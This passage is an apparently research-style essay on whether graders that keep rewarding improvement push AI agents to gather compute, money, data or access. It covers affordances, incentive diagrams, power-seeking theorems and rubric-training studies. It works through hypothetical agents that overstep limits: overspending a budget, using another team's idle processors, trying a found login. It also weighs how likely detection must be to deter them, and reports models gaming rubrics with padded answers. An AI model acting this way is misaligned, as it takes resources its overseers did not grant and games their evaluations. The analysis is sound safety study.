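# When a grader that always rewards more leads an AI agent to gather resources: the role of tools, permissions, budgets and persistent state

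## The claim and the terms it depends on

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with supporting software, that works through a task in steps. It takes in the available information, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Developers train and test agents by scoring their work, and whatever produces the score is the grader. The grader may be a test that code passes or fails, a formula based on a measurement such as running time, a reward model (a network that predicts how much people would like an answer), or a language model that marks the work against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

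Some graders have a maximum score, while others give a higher score for better work however good the work already is. AI safety researchers have long argued that resources help with almost any goal, so an agent under pressure to keep doing better might start to gather them. Resource acquisition here means gaining compute, data, time, money or access beyond what the people who set the task assigned for it. A narrower claim, which experiments can test, is that this pressure leads to gathering only when the agent has particular tools, permissions, budgets and stores of saved work. Under this claim, an agent that can only write would produce longer or more polished writing instead.

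### How a score becomes pressure

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. In the standard set-up the agent observes a state s and takes an action a, which it draws from its policy π, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The environment then moves to a new state with probability P(s′|s, a) and returns a reward r(s, a). The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards shrunk by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

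V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Training searches for a policy with a high value. The agent's action space is the set of things it can do at each step. An episode is one run of a task, from the first step to the score, and training usually credits actions only within that span.

With language models, the reward often comes once, at the end. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training against rubrics, describes a typical method. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt, a judge model scores each one, and the training algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. It then adjusts the model so that answers like the higher-scoring ones become more likely. Whatever raised the score becomes more common, even if the model doesn't know that a score exists. If all eight answers score the same, the model learns nothing from the group about which to prefer. When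 the researchers tried a reward that gave credit only to answers that met every criterion in the rubric, about two thirds of the groups ended in such ties.

The other route is to tell an agent to maximise a score. For example, someone gives it a slow program and a timing script and asks for the fastest version it can produce. No training takes place. The score influences the agent through the model's reading of the instruction, and again each time the agent runs the script and tries to beat its last result. The two routes provide different evidence. Training can only strengthen behaviour that occurred at least once and scored well, whereas an instructed agent may do something on its first attempt that no grader ever rewarded. It may also stop at a good enough result, despite being told to maximise the score.

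### When a grader stops giving marks

A saturating grader gives full marks for meeting a fixed standard and nothing for exceeding it. For example, if full marks require passing forty tests, a program that passes them all gains nothing from more elegant code. A non-saturating grader gives a higher score for better work at every level the agent can reach. Grading a program on its running time works this way as long as the agent can still make it faster. An unreachable target is easy to confuse with a non-saturating grader, but it is a fixed standard that the agent can't meet with the means it was given, such as a ten-second limit for a job that needs twenty seconds on the only available processor. Because the agent can't reach the standard, its incentive to improve never ends.

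Now take a task that looks bounded: write a market report on electric bicycles in Germany. A person would hand in something decent and go home. Suppose instead that a rubric marks the report. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent to write long research reports, and they set out the usual scoring formula. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, a judge model gives it a mark jₖ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and

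score = Σ wₖ jₖ ÷ Σ (positive weights only)

So the score can't exceed 1. Strictly speaking, a fixed rubric is a saturating grader, and an agent that satisfied every criterion would have nothing left to gain. In practice, agents score well below the maximum. DR Tulu-8B, the agent that Shao and colleagues trained, averaged 65.6 out of 100 over four sets of long-form questions, and the best system in their comparison averaged 65.8. An agent scoring at that level can nearly always add something that earns another fraction of a mark.

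A weighted sum also makes it easy to raise the score by adding material. Each criterion met adds a fixed amount, regardless of the effort involved or any errors elsewhere in the report. A paragraph on battery recycling counts the same whether or not the sales figures are right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this incentive directly by editing a model's answers and scoring them again. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required still raised the reward by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine. Presumably some of it met criteria by luck.

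A rubric can also change during training. Shao and colleagues had a language model write new criteria by comparing the agent's latest reports. Their system then dropped the new criteria on which all the reports scored alike and kept those that separated the reports most. If every report now cites a market size, citing one no longer gives a report an advantage, and the rubric instead rewards whatever the better reports do that the others don't. This is a sensible way to keep training useful, but it also means that the task has no finished state, at least while the reports differ in ways that the rubric-writing model can describe. A reward model has much the same effect more simply, since it has no list of criteria to exhaust and will generally score one of two good reports above the other.

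Whether a grader saturates therefore depends on both the grader and the agent. A small model can work indefinitely toward the same twenty criteria that a strong model fully meets.

### Affordances

The term "affordance", for what an agent's surroundings let it do, comes from the psychology of perception. The American psychologist Gibson coined the noun in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, to refer to both the environment and the animal. The affordances of an environment are what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A rigid, flat surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height differs between children and adults, so the same bench can be a seat for one and an obstacle for the other. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. Tools can add affordances. A chimpanzee behind bars can use a stick to rake in a banana that was out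 of reach, and Gibson describes the stick in that use as an extension of the arm. He adds that people have reshaped the land to change what it affords them, which is relevant to agents that can alter their own surroundings.

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, turned this into a definition for reinforcement learning. They start with the intent of an action, which is the result that the action should bring about: for each state s, a probability distribution Iₐ(s) over the states that should follow action a. The intent holds to degree ε in state s when the real outcome comes close enough to it,

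d( Iₐ(s), P(·|s, a) ) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The affordance is then the set of all state-action pairs for which this is true. In a grid of cells with walls, "move left" belongs to the affordance everywhere except in the cells against the left-hand wall, where the agent would push and stay put.

Their paper is about faster planning and doesn't address safety, but two of its points apply here. First, a coffee machine affords making coffee even when the agent should go to sleep soon and coffee would harm it. What an agent can do is therefore a separate question from what it has reason to do, and the grader affects only the second. Second, if each state affords only one action, only one policy is possible, and enlarging the set of workable actions never reduces the number of policies that could turn out to be best. More affordances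 mean more candidate policies for scoring well, and some of the new ones may involve gathering resources.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024), from the London organisation Apollo Research, brought the word "affordance" into AI auditing. Sharkey and colleagues define a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities it currently has for influencing the world, and their usual example is internet access. They use the idea to divide the loose term "capability" into three. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do after using its present affordances to get more. In their example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with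 a web browser it could find a calculator and get the sum right.

Reachability is the part that matters most for resource acquisition, because one affordance, such as a browser, may lead to many more. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish capabilities, which are what a system could do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. An auditor can learn only about capabilities from a list of an agent's tools.

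### Tools, permissions, budgets and persistent state

For a language-model agent, an affordance is something in its surroundings that it can use to change the world beyond its own output. An output-only agent has none, because it can only produce the text that the grader will mark. Four kinds of affordance matter for gathering resources.

Tools are the most visible, and include a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer), a web browser and a payment interface. Permissions are what the agent's accounts and tools technically let it do, which often differs from what its instructions allow. Suppose the market-report agent has an account with a data vendor that accepts orders up to 5,000 euros, and a brief that says to spend no more than 200. Its permission extends to 5,000 euros, and only its own conduct enforces the 200-euro limit. An agent can also lack a permission that its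 instructions assume, as when a brief tells it to consult a sales database but nobody has given it the password. Most of the interesting behaviour happens where permissions and instructions differ, so an incident report that says an agent "had permission" is of little use until the reader knows whether its accounts and tools allowed the action or its instructions did.

A budget is the limit on steps, tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), hours, processors or money within which the agent works. Although it is a limit, it is included among the affordances because a loose budget leaves room to start things that a tight one would cut off, a tight budget gives the agent a reason to look for more, and a budget stored in a file the agent can edit is itself a resource to acquire. Persistent state is anything the agent writes that outlasts the current run and that a later run or another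 agent can read, such as a folder of notes or a job that starts again every night. It lets the agent affect what happens after the episode ends, although training that credits actions only within an episode gives no direct reward for what a later run gains.

The resources the agent might gather with all this are mostly compute, data, time and access. Money also counts, mainly because it buys the others. Access is unusual because a login doesn't improve a report until the agent uses it to get something else.

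### The market report with and without tools

Two agents could write the bicycle report under the same rubric, one of them output-only and the other with a shell, web search, a paid data account and a folder of notes that it can read next time. They would have different ways of doing better on the rubric's criteria.

| Criterion | Text only | Shell, search, data account, notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the current size of the market | Recall a figure, or invent one and phrase it with confidence | Search for the figure, or buy a dataset |
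| Forecasts sales with a margin of error | Write down a plausible range | Fit a statistical model and rerun it on more processors |
| Covers regional differences | Add paragraphs | Download sales records, or look for a way into closed ones |
| Builds on earlier findings | Use whatever the prompt contains | Read the notes of the last run and leave more for the next |

Much of the right-hand column is ordinary diligence. An agent that runs a search with the tool it was given, or spends 150 of its 200 euros on a dataset, is using assigned means. Acquisition begins when it places the 900-euro order that the account happens to accept, or starts jobs on idle processors that belong to another team. Trying a login it finds in a configuration file would also count, as would keeping a background job running after the deadline. Any of these could improve the report, and a grader that receives only the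 finished report will score the better forecast higher and cannot penalize how the agent obtained it.

Many real agents fall between the two columns. The agent that Shao and colleagues trained could think, call a tool, cite, or answer. Its tools were a web search, a page reader and a search of scientific papers, which only return text. Such an agent can collect information, but it cannot rent a processor or open an account. It did learn to choose among its tools, using paper search for 90% of its calls on scientific questions and the web tools for about 55% on general ones. Pressure from the rubric alone may not explain this, because the researchers had first trained the model on another model's examples of tool use and had added a separate reward for searching.

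### The two halves of the claim

The first half of the claim says that without affordances, a non-saturating grader changes only the agent's output. This is partly true by definition, because an agent whose only action is to write can do nothing else. Experiments can still show how the pressure affects the writing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, trained answers ran to four times the length of untrained ones. The first half could also be false in two ways. First, readers may act on the text. If the bicycle report urges the client to buy a certain dataset, and the client buys it and passes it on for the next edition, the agent has obtained data through a person. Second, training may have effects that appear only later. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a model training on a fixed body of text can do very little at the time, while its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal. Habits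 could conceivably build up in the same way and show only once someone gives the model a shell, in which case a text-only experiment would miss them.

The second half of the claim is that an agent with certain affordances will gather resources. This can be tested only if the claim specifies which affordances, so the experiment has to add them one at a time while keeping the task and grader the same. That comparison doesn't show whether the type of grader matters. Gathering helps the agent only when the extra resource adds more to its score than getting it takes away, and this can also be true under a saturating grader if the agent is still short of full marks. To attribute the gathering to a grader that always rewards more, an experimenter also has to hold the affordances fixed and compare that grader with one that stops rewarding more at a standard the agent can meet. The wording of the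 brief matters too. If it tells the agent to use whatever it can find, and the agent finds some idle processors, the experiment mostly measures whether the agent follows instructions.

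## Formal arguments about when gathering resources raises the score

Whether gathering resources can raise a score depends on what the agent's actions can affect. If it can, the agent's gain depends on how long the gathering takes, how much it adds to later work, and how much extra quality the grader still rewards. Causal influence diagrams show what can affect what without requiring these quantities, so they are a convenient starting point.

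### Paths from an action to the score

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. One node stands for the agent's decision, one for its score (which this literature calls utility), and the rest for facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which is a reason to influence something because doing so changes the score. Let X be the number of processors the agent has, and let X_d be the number it would have if it made decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes, some decision d makes

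E[ U(X_d) ] ≠ E[ U ]

The right-hand side is the score the agent can expect. The left-hand side is the score it could expect if X changed as d would change it and everything else about its decision stayed the same.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through X, to the score. The two directions of this result differ in strength. If the path is missing, no choice of numbers can produce an incentive. If the path is there, some choice of numbers would produce one, but the actual numbers might not. For the two agents that could write the report on electric bicycles, the paths look like this:

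- Output-only agent: decision → report → score
- Agent with a shell: decision → processors → forecast → report → score

The agent with a shell can also write the report directly, so it has the short path as well. For the output-only agent, processors might still matter, since a faster machine could let it think for longer before answering. The diagram would then have an arrow from processors to the report, but none from the decision to the processors. Everitt and colleagues would say that processors have value of control, because anyone who could set their number would score higher, but that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an early version of this work, explains that the distinction is needed because an older definition counted events that an agent could not feasibly bring about, and so overstated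 its incentives. If readers act on the text before the score arrives, even an output-only agent has a longer path. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) examines this case for a question-answering system.

A designer can cut the path from the agent's decision to the score either before or after the resource. Taking away the shell removes the arrow from the decision to the processors. Alternatively, the designer can change the score so that the resource no longer affects it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It has an incentive to shift users' opinions, because more emotional users may be easier to predict. If it is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user, it gains nothing by shifting opinions. Similarly, a grader that reran the agent's forecasting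 code on one fixed machine would reduce the benefit of extra processors, although the agent could still use them to find better code.

The diagrams have two limits that matter when interpreting incidents. They leave out side effects, so if disk space doesn't affect an agent's score, they show no incentive to control it, even if every optimal policy fills a shared disk with log files. They also don't show how strong an incentive is, and working that out takes a numerical example.

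### Twenty steps of work

Suppose the bicycle-report agent has a budget of T = 20 steps, and each step of ordinary work adds 1 unit of quality. It can instead spend c = 4 steps getting onto another team's idle processors, after which every step adds m = 3 units. The score equals the quality. Ordinary work gives 20. Gathering first leaves 16 steps at 3 units each, which gives 48. In general, gathering wins when

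m(T − c) > T, or equivalently T > mc ÷ (m − 1)

and with these numbers the threshold is 12 ÷ 2 = 6 steps.

With a budget of 5 steps, gathering processors lowers the score from 5 units to 3. The agent still has an instrumental control incentive on the processors, because the definition changes only the processors and holds everything else fixed. If the agent had the extra processors without spending steps to get them, five steps of work would produce 15 units instead of 5. The four steps spent gathering affect the score separately, by reducing the time left for writing. An incentive in this technical sense means that a resource would help if the agent could have it without spending steps, so finding out whether the agent gains by gathering it requires comparing whole plans.

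Changing the grader changes the comparison, even with the same agent and the same 20 steps.

| Grader | Ordinary work | Gathering first | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts | 20 | 48 | Gathering |
| Full marks at 10 units | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Full marks at 10 units, bonus for finishing early | Done at step 10 | Done at step 8 | Gathering |
| Target of 40 units, partial credit | 20 | 40 | Gathering |
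| Target of 40 units, pass or fail | Fail | Pass | Gathering |

The saturating grader removes the gain from gathering by producing a tie, which is weak protection because a small bonus for speed or some uncertainty breaks it. Suppose each step of work succeeds only half the time. Twenty ordinary steps then reach 10 units with a probability of about 59%, whereas sixteen steps at 3 units each need only four successes and reach 10 units about 99% of the time. A grader with a ceiling removes the incentive to gather only if the agent can be fairly sure of reaching the ceiling with the resources it already has.

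A target the agent cannot reach with its assigned means is an extreme case of the same thing. With a target of 40 and partial credit, every unit the agent can produce with those means still raises its score, as it would under a grader with no ceiling. If the target is pass or fail, the agent earns nothing unless it gathers. A target of 40 and a grader with no ceiling give different incentives only after the agent has gathered. With the target, the agent has full marks at 40 units and no reason to gather again. Without a ceiling, more gathering could still raise its score. If the same four steps tripled its output each time, two rounds would give 108 units and four rounds 324. Some impossible tasks give no incentive to gather at all. If the target were 60, the grader pass or fail, and the agent able to gather only once, it would fail whether or not it gathered.

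Using another team's processors may also get the agent caught. Let q be the probability of detection, and suppose detection means a score of zero. Gathering then pays when

48(1 − q) > 20

that is, when q is below about 58%. A milder penalty permits a lot more. If the grader only takes back the benefit, leaving the agent with the 16 units that its remaining steps would have produced anyway, gathering pays up to a detection probability of 87.5%. Under the pass-or-fail target of 40 it pays at any probability short of certainty, since ordinary work scores zero too and the agent has nothing to lose. Of the cases in this example, the all-or-nothing test that the agent can't pass honestly creates the incentive that is hardest to deter.

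### When every best plan gathers

The example has one resource and one way of getting it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a more general model, in which the universe consists of regions that each have a state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total value.

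The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that may need resources to start but eventually returns them and yields new ones. For example, building solar panels uses energy at first, but the panels return it later. Suppose the state of a region doesn't matter to the agent. If a cheap lunch is available there using only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan gathers resources in that region. The stronger theorem adds a condition. If the gathered resources also make possible a better result than the best the agent can get with no resources from outside, then *every* optimal plan gathers resources.

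The tie in the table is a case of this more general result. Under a grader that gives full marks at 10 units, u is already the maximum, so only the weaker theorem applies. Gathering is then among the best plans, but so is leaving the processors alone. With no ceiling, or with a target of 40, gathering resources yields more than u, so an agent that maximises its score must do it.

Another theorem covers agents that do place some value on the region. If the most they could lose there is Δu, every optimal plan still gathers resources as long as the result exceeds u + Δu. In the example, gathering is worth 28 units, so the best plan would stay the same even if the grader deducted 10 units for using the other team's processors.

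Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world of bits in which the agent scores for bits set to 1. It can burn a bit in any region to gain a unit of energy, then use that energy to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. If a region's bits earn the agent nothing, and the other regions start with at least as many zeros as that region has bits, every optimal plan burns all of the region's bits, or all but one. The condition about zeros ensures that the agent still has a use for the energy, as a grader without a ceiling does.

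The formal model may carry over only partly to a language-model agent, because it leaves out the lost working time that decided the 5-step case. Its agent acts in every region at once, so gathering in one place never delays work in another, and no deadline cuts the plan short. That is roughly the worked example with c set to zero, where any multiplier above 1 raises the score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note other simplifications. The agent finds the best plan exactly, which makes it more or less omniscient. It also stands outside its environment, so the model can represent computing power only crudely, even though compute would be the resource most useful to a software agent. They also caution that an agent that stops at a good enough result might still reach its threshold by building another powerful agent that doesn't stop.

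### What most goals would favour

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from an agent with a given goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, left the goal open and asked which actions would be best for most goals. They define the power of a state as the value an agent could get from it, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E_R[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

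Here V*_R(s) is the total discounted reward of the best policy starting in s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has power ½, the expected value of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has power ⅔, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

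The theorems rest on a symmetry argument. Suppose going left leads to one set of possible futures, and going right leads to a copy of that set plus some more. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the left-hand futures with those of their copies on the right makes right better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so no more than half of the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards favour left. One version of the theorem holds at every discount rate but needs exact symmetries that few environments have. Another applies far more widely, but only when the agent is maximising its average reward over an unlimited future. That version covers the game Pac-Man, where being caught leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others, so the optimal player avoids the ghosts for most reward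 functions.

Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1. They also show that the action leading to more power can be suboptimal. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with power ¾ and another to a state with power ⅔, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. Similarly, the bicycle agent with only 5 steps would gain capacity by going for the processors but would score worse.

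These theorems bear on affordances because their conclusions depend on which options are available. An agent with a shell can run a few commands and then still write any report it could have written at the start, so the futures reachable after using the shell seem to include a copy of those reachable by writing immediately. But under a 20-step limit, an agent that spends four steps on commands can no longer write a report that needs all 20, so the symmetry the theorems rely on fails. The theorems are therefore least informative about agents on tight budgets.

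Applied to an output-only agent, the argument gives a correct but nearly useless result. Ending an answer at a given word leads to exactly one finished text, while continuing leads to a great many, so continuing is better under most ways of assigning rewards to finished texts. This is only because a randomly chosen text is unlikely to be the best one. Finding out whether a particular grader favours length requires looking at that grader. The same caution applies to resources. A result about "most reward functions" is useful to someone who doesn't know what an agent will be optimising, but a person who wrote the rubric can work out directly whether more processors would help meet it.

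### Short episodes and a sealed room

Shortening the time over which an agent collects rewards can discourage gathering that takes time to pay off, but it may not if the gains persist and the agent's objective includes later episodes. Suppose the agent in the earlier example works through two episodes of 5 steps each. Ordinary work gives 5 + 5 = 10. If the agent gathers in the first episode and keeps the processors for the second, it gets 3 + 15 = 18. If the processors disappear after the first episode, gathering then gives at most 3 + 5 = 8. If they remain but the agent maximises only the current episode's score, it still won't give up 2 units now for 10 later. When both conditions hold, gathering gives the higher total if the second episode has more than a fifth of the weight of the first.

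*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that can't raise its reward by gaining power in the outside world. Its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text to a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any steps left over receive a reward of zero. The agent chooses its actions to maximise the reward of the current episode only, and those rewards are already fixed by the time anything it wrote can affect the outside world. In a causal influence diagram, no path runs from its actions through the outside world to the rewards it is maximising.

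The outside world would be irrelevant to the agent's score even if the operator could give higher marks for better work without limit. The agent still has an incentive to influence whatever is in the room, including the operator's opinion. Cohen and colleagues accept that it would aim for convincing answers, which are correct only as far as the operator can tell.

The diagram doesn't show that the agent has to learn how its rewards are produced, which is difficult because more than one theory fits the evidence. The reward might be what the operator types, or it might be whatever number is stored in a certain memory cell. Under the second theory, the agent could increase its reward by tricking the operator into having someone alter that cell later. Both theories make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise theories according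 to how much memory is needed to work out the events of an episode, expecting that a theory that also tracks the outside world will need more. They prove that with a severe enough penalty, the agent will, with high probability, eventually settle on a theory that gives it no reason to influence the outside world.

The proof needs several assumptions. The true environment must be among the theories the agent considers, a demanding requirement that makes the agent impossible to run in practice. Accurate theories that make the reward depend on the outside world must need more memory. Nobody can have tampered with the computer, and the room must be sealed. Current agents with web access and a folder of notes satisfy hardly any of these assumptions. More generally, Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a diagram don't show that the agent will behave nicely. This applies to every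 diagram in this section, because a diagram describes the actual situation, while the agent acts on what it has learned about that situation.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

Nearly all the results so far concern agents that follow the best available plan, and training doesn't produce such agents. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They show that agents tend to seek power if their decision-making is retargetable, which means roughly that changing an agent's objective can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They also show that many decision procedures meet this condition, including some that learn by interacting with an environment and fall well short of optimal.

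That still treats the objective as drawn at random, when training is supposed to select it. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training leaves the agent with a goal, and they consider every goal that would make its behaviour in training optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Training does not constrain how much value a goal assigns to situations the agent never met, so Krakovna and Kramar can shuffle those values and use the same symmetry argument. Suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on, and carrying on gives access to n states that it could keep returning to. If it gives enough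 weight to the future, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with its training favour carrying on, which is nine in ten when there are nine such states.

This theorem is about shutdown, and extending it to gathering resources would take further work. It assumes that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, which is one of the simplifications Krakovna and Kramar would like others to examine. It also assumes that no situation from training can be reached from the new one. That looks doubtful for a model that trained on text alone and then receives a shell, because the model can still write the same sort of report it wrote in training.

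The worked example shows another way training can miss the best plan. An agent that starts toward the processors but gives up after two steps ends with 18 units, less than if it had never tried, so training makes such attempts rarer. Only a complete attempt earns 48. If one run in a hundred includes a complete attempt, a group of eight runs, the group size in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, contains at least one about 8% of the time. When a single command is enough to get the processors, there are no partial attempts for training to discourage, and the first success already scores higher than the other runs in its group. An instructed agent can avoid the problem by working out the whole plan before acting.

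### How far the general thesis reaches

Most of these models rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as survival and resources, help with so many different goals that intelligent agents will tend to pursue them whatever their goals are. Philosophers disagree about how much of this is true. Dmitri Gallow (2024) separates the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue whatever is useful in that way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) summarises Gallow as accepting that some goals are convergent but not thinking that power-seeking is one of them. David Thorstad (2024) examined the formal theorems and argued that they fail to show what their proponents claim. Both philosophers argue that the case for expecting agents to seek power is weaker than it looks, but neither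 tries to prove that agents won't seek it.

Tarsney objects that the theorems assume a particular kind of goal, usually a sum of rewards over time, and a particular kind of environment, such as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's separate regions. He uses a more abstract set-up, in which an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected value of the outcome under a randomly generated set of preferences. In that setting he finds that power is a convergent goal on several definitions. But he proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options by power. Which option gives more power often depends on the agent's goals, and in those cases the general thesis makes no prediction. He expects the thesis to be more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

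A bicycle-report agent choosing between more processors and a better data account is far from absolute power, and it faces the kind of choice Tarsney has in mind. Processors and data each open up options that the other does not. It is easier to tell which is worth more here than in the general debate, because the experimenter knows the grader. If most of the marks are for regional coverage, data is worth more, and if most are for a tight margin of error, processors may be. Gallow's and Thorstad's objections to claims about most possible goals do not affect the arithmetic of 20 against 48. Theorems about scores cannot establish whether a given agent acts to maximise the score, so that question remains open.

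### Predictions for experiments

The theory's firmest prediction is that a tool should have no effect if it cannot help raise the score. For example, a payment tool should make no difference in a task where no purchase can raise the score, however many extra marks the grader offers. If a tool can help, the amount of gathering should depend on the budget and on how many steps it takes to get the resource. In the worked example, reducing those steps from four to one lowers the break-even budget from 6 steps to 1.5. As an experimenter shortens the budget, gathering that takes many steps should therefore disappear before gathering that takes one command.

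With the same tools, a grader with no ceiling should lead an agent to gather more resources than a standard it can comfortably meet, and so should a target it cannot reach. Blocking the ordinary way of finishing a task should also increase gathering, because it can make a reachable standard unreachable. Even a reachable standard should lead to some gathering if the agent is unsure of meeting it or scores higher for finishing sooner. Experiments that compare graders therefore need to report how often the agent meets the standard honestly.

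Persistent state should matter when what the agent saves is useful later and its objective extends to the later run. An agent that maximises one episode's score has no reason to leave anything for later runs just because it has a writable folder. How much detection deters gathering should depend on what the agent would have earned by honest work, so monitoring that works on feasible tasks could fail on impossible ones.

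These are predictions about incentives, and an actual model can depart from them in either direction. If gathering would raise the score and the model doesn't do it, the model may never have found the plan, or it may be following an instruction or a trained habit of staying within its limits. If the model gathers when doing so lowers its score, the grader's pressure in that task can't explain it, and the experimenter should look at the wording of the prompt or at what the model learned elsewhere.

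## Training experiments in which the model can only write text

The simplest way to test the first half of the claim is to train models that can only write text. Three studies from 2026 trained such models against rubrics, mostly on medical and science questions. The answers grew much longer, as the claim predicts. In medicine, they also got worse on measures that the training did not reward, and length alone doesn't explain the decline.

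### Rubric training step by step

A parent might write that their baby has a fever. The training data pairs this message with a rubric, typically about thirty short criteria, each with a weight. One criterion might be that the answer lists at least three warning signs, and another that it advises seeing a doctor. The model writes a group of answers to the message, sixteen in two of the three studies. For each answer, the judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and the weighted sum gives a reward R between 0 and 1.

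The training algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the answer compares with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each training step makes an answer's words more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A run repeats this for several hundred steps.

Because advantages are divided by σ, the pressure to outscore the rest of the group doesn't fade as the model approaches full marks. Two answers that score 0.50 and 0.52 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two answers that score 0.97 and 0.99. The pressure stops only when all the answers to a question tie. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubric Dropout* that late in their main medical run, the training judge was awarding about 98% of the available marks. Even then, any remaining difference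 between answers counted in full.

Rubric-based grading can favour longer answers because most of the weight goes to criteria that reward including something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the absence of something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong.

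That comes to about 26 criteria per prompt. If they all had equal weight, roughly 23 would reward presence and two would reward absence, and each would be worth a little under 4 points out of 100. Suppose the model adds a paragraph with a 20% chance of meeting one more presence criterion and a 5% chance of breaking an absence criterion. The expected gain is (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ 26, or about 0.6 points. The model loses no points for the extra length, and it loses points for a false statement only if one of the two absence criteria covers it. Under such a rubric, the model should keep adding paragraphs as long as each is more likely to meet a criterion than to break one.

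### What happened to the answers

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They ran the training twice in each subject, once with a weak judge grading the answers and once with a stronger one. A panel of three leading models from different companies also graded the answers, but its grades did not affect the training. The weak judge's grades matched the panel's on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge's matched on 92% in both subjects.

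In the medical run with the stronger judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. With the weak judge, medical answers grew to about four times their original length. Science answers grew less, to 2.4 times with the weak judge and 1.6 times with the stronger one.

In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gains came on the presence criteria, which carried most of the weight. The trained model met 42.5% of them, up from 27.6%, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Some of the gain was easy to achieve. The largest rise in any category was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can meet those criteria by ending every answer with the same advice to consult a professional.

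The panel then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, they rated the trained model's answers about 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

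The drop in factual correctness is consistent with the model making more claims at about the same error rate. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria made more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). Readers would therefore see more errors even if each claim were as reliable as before.

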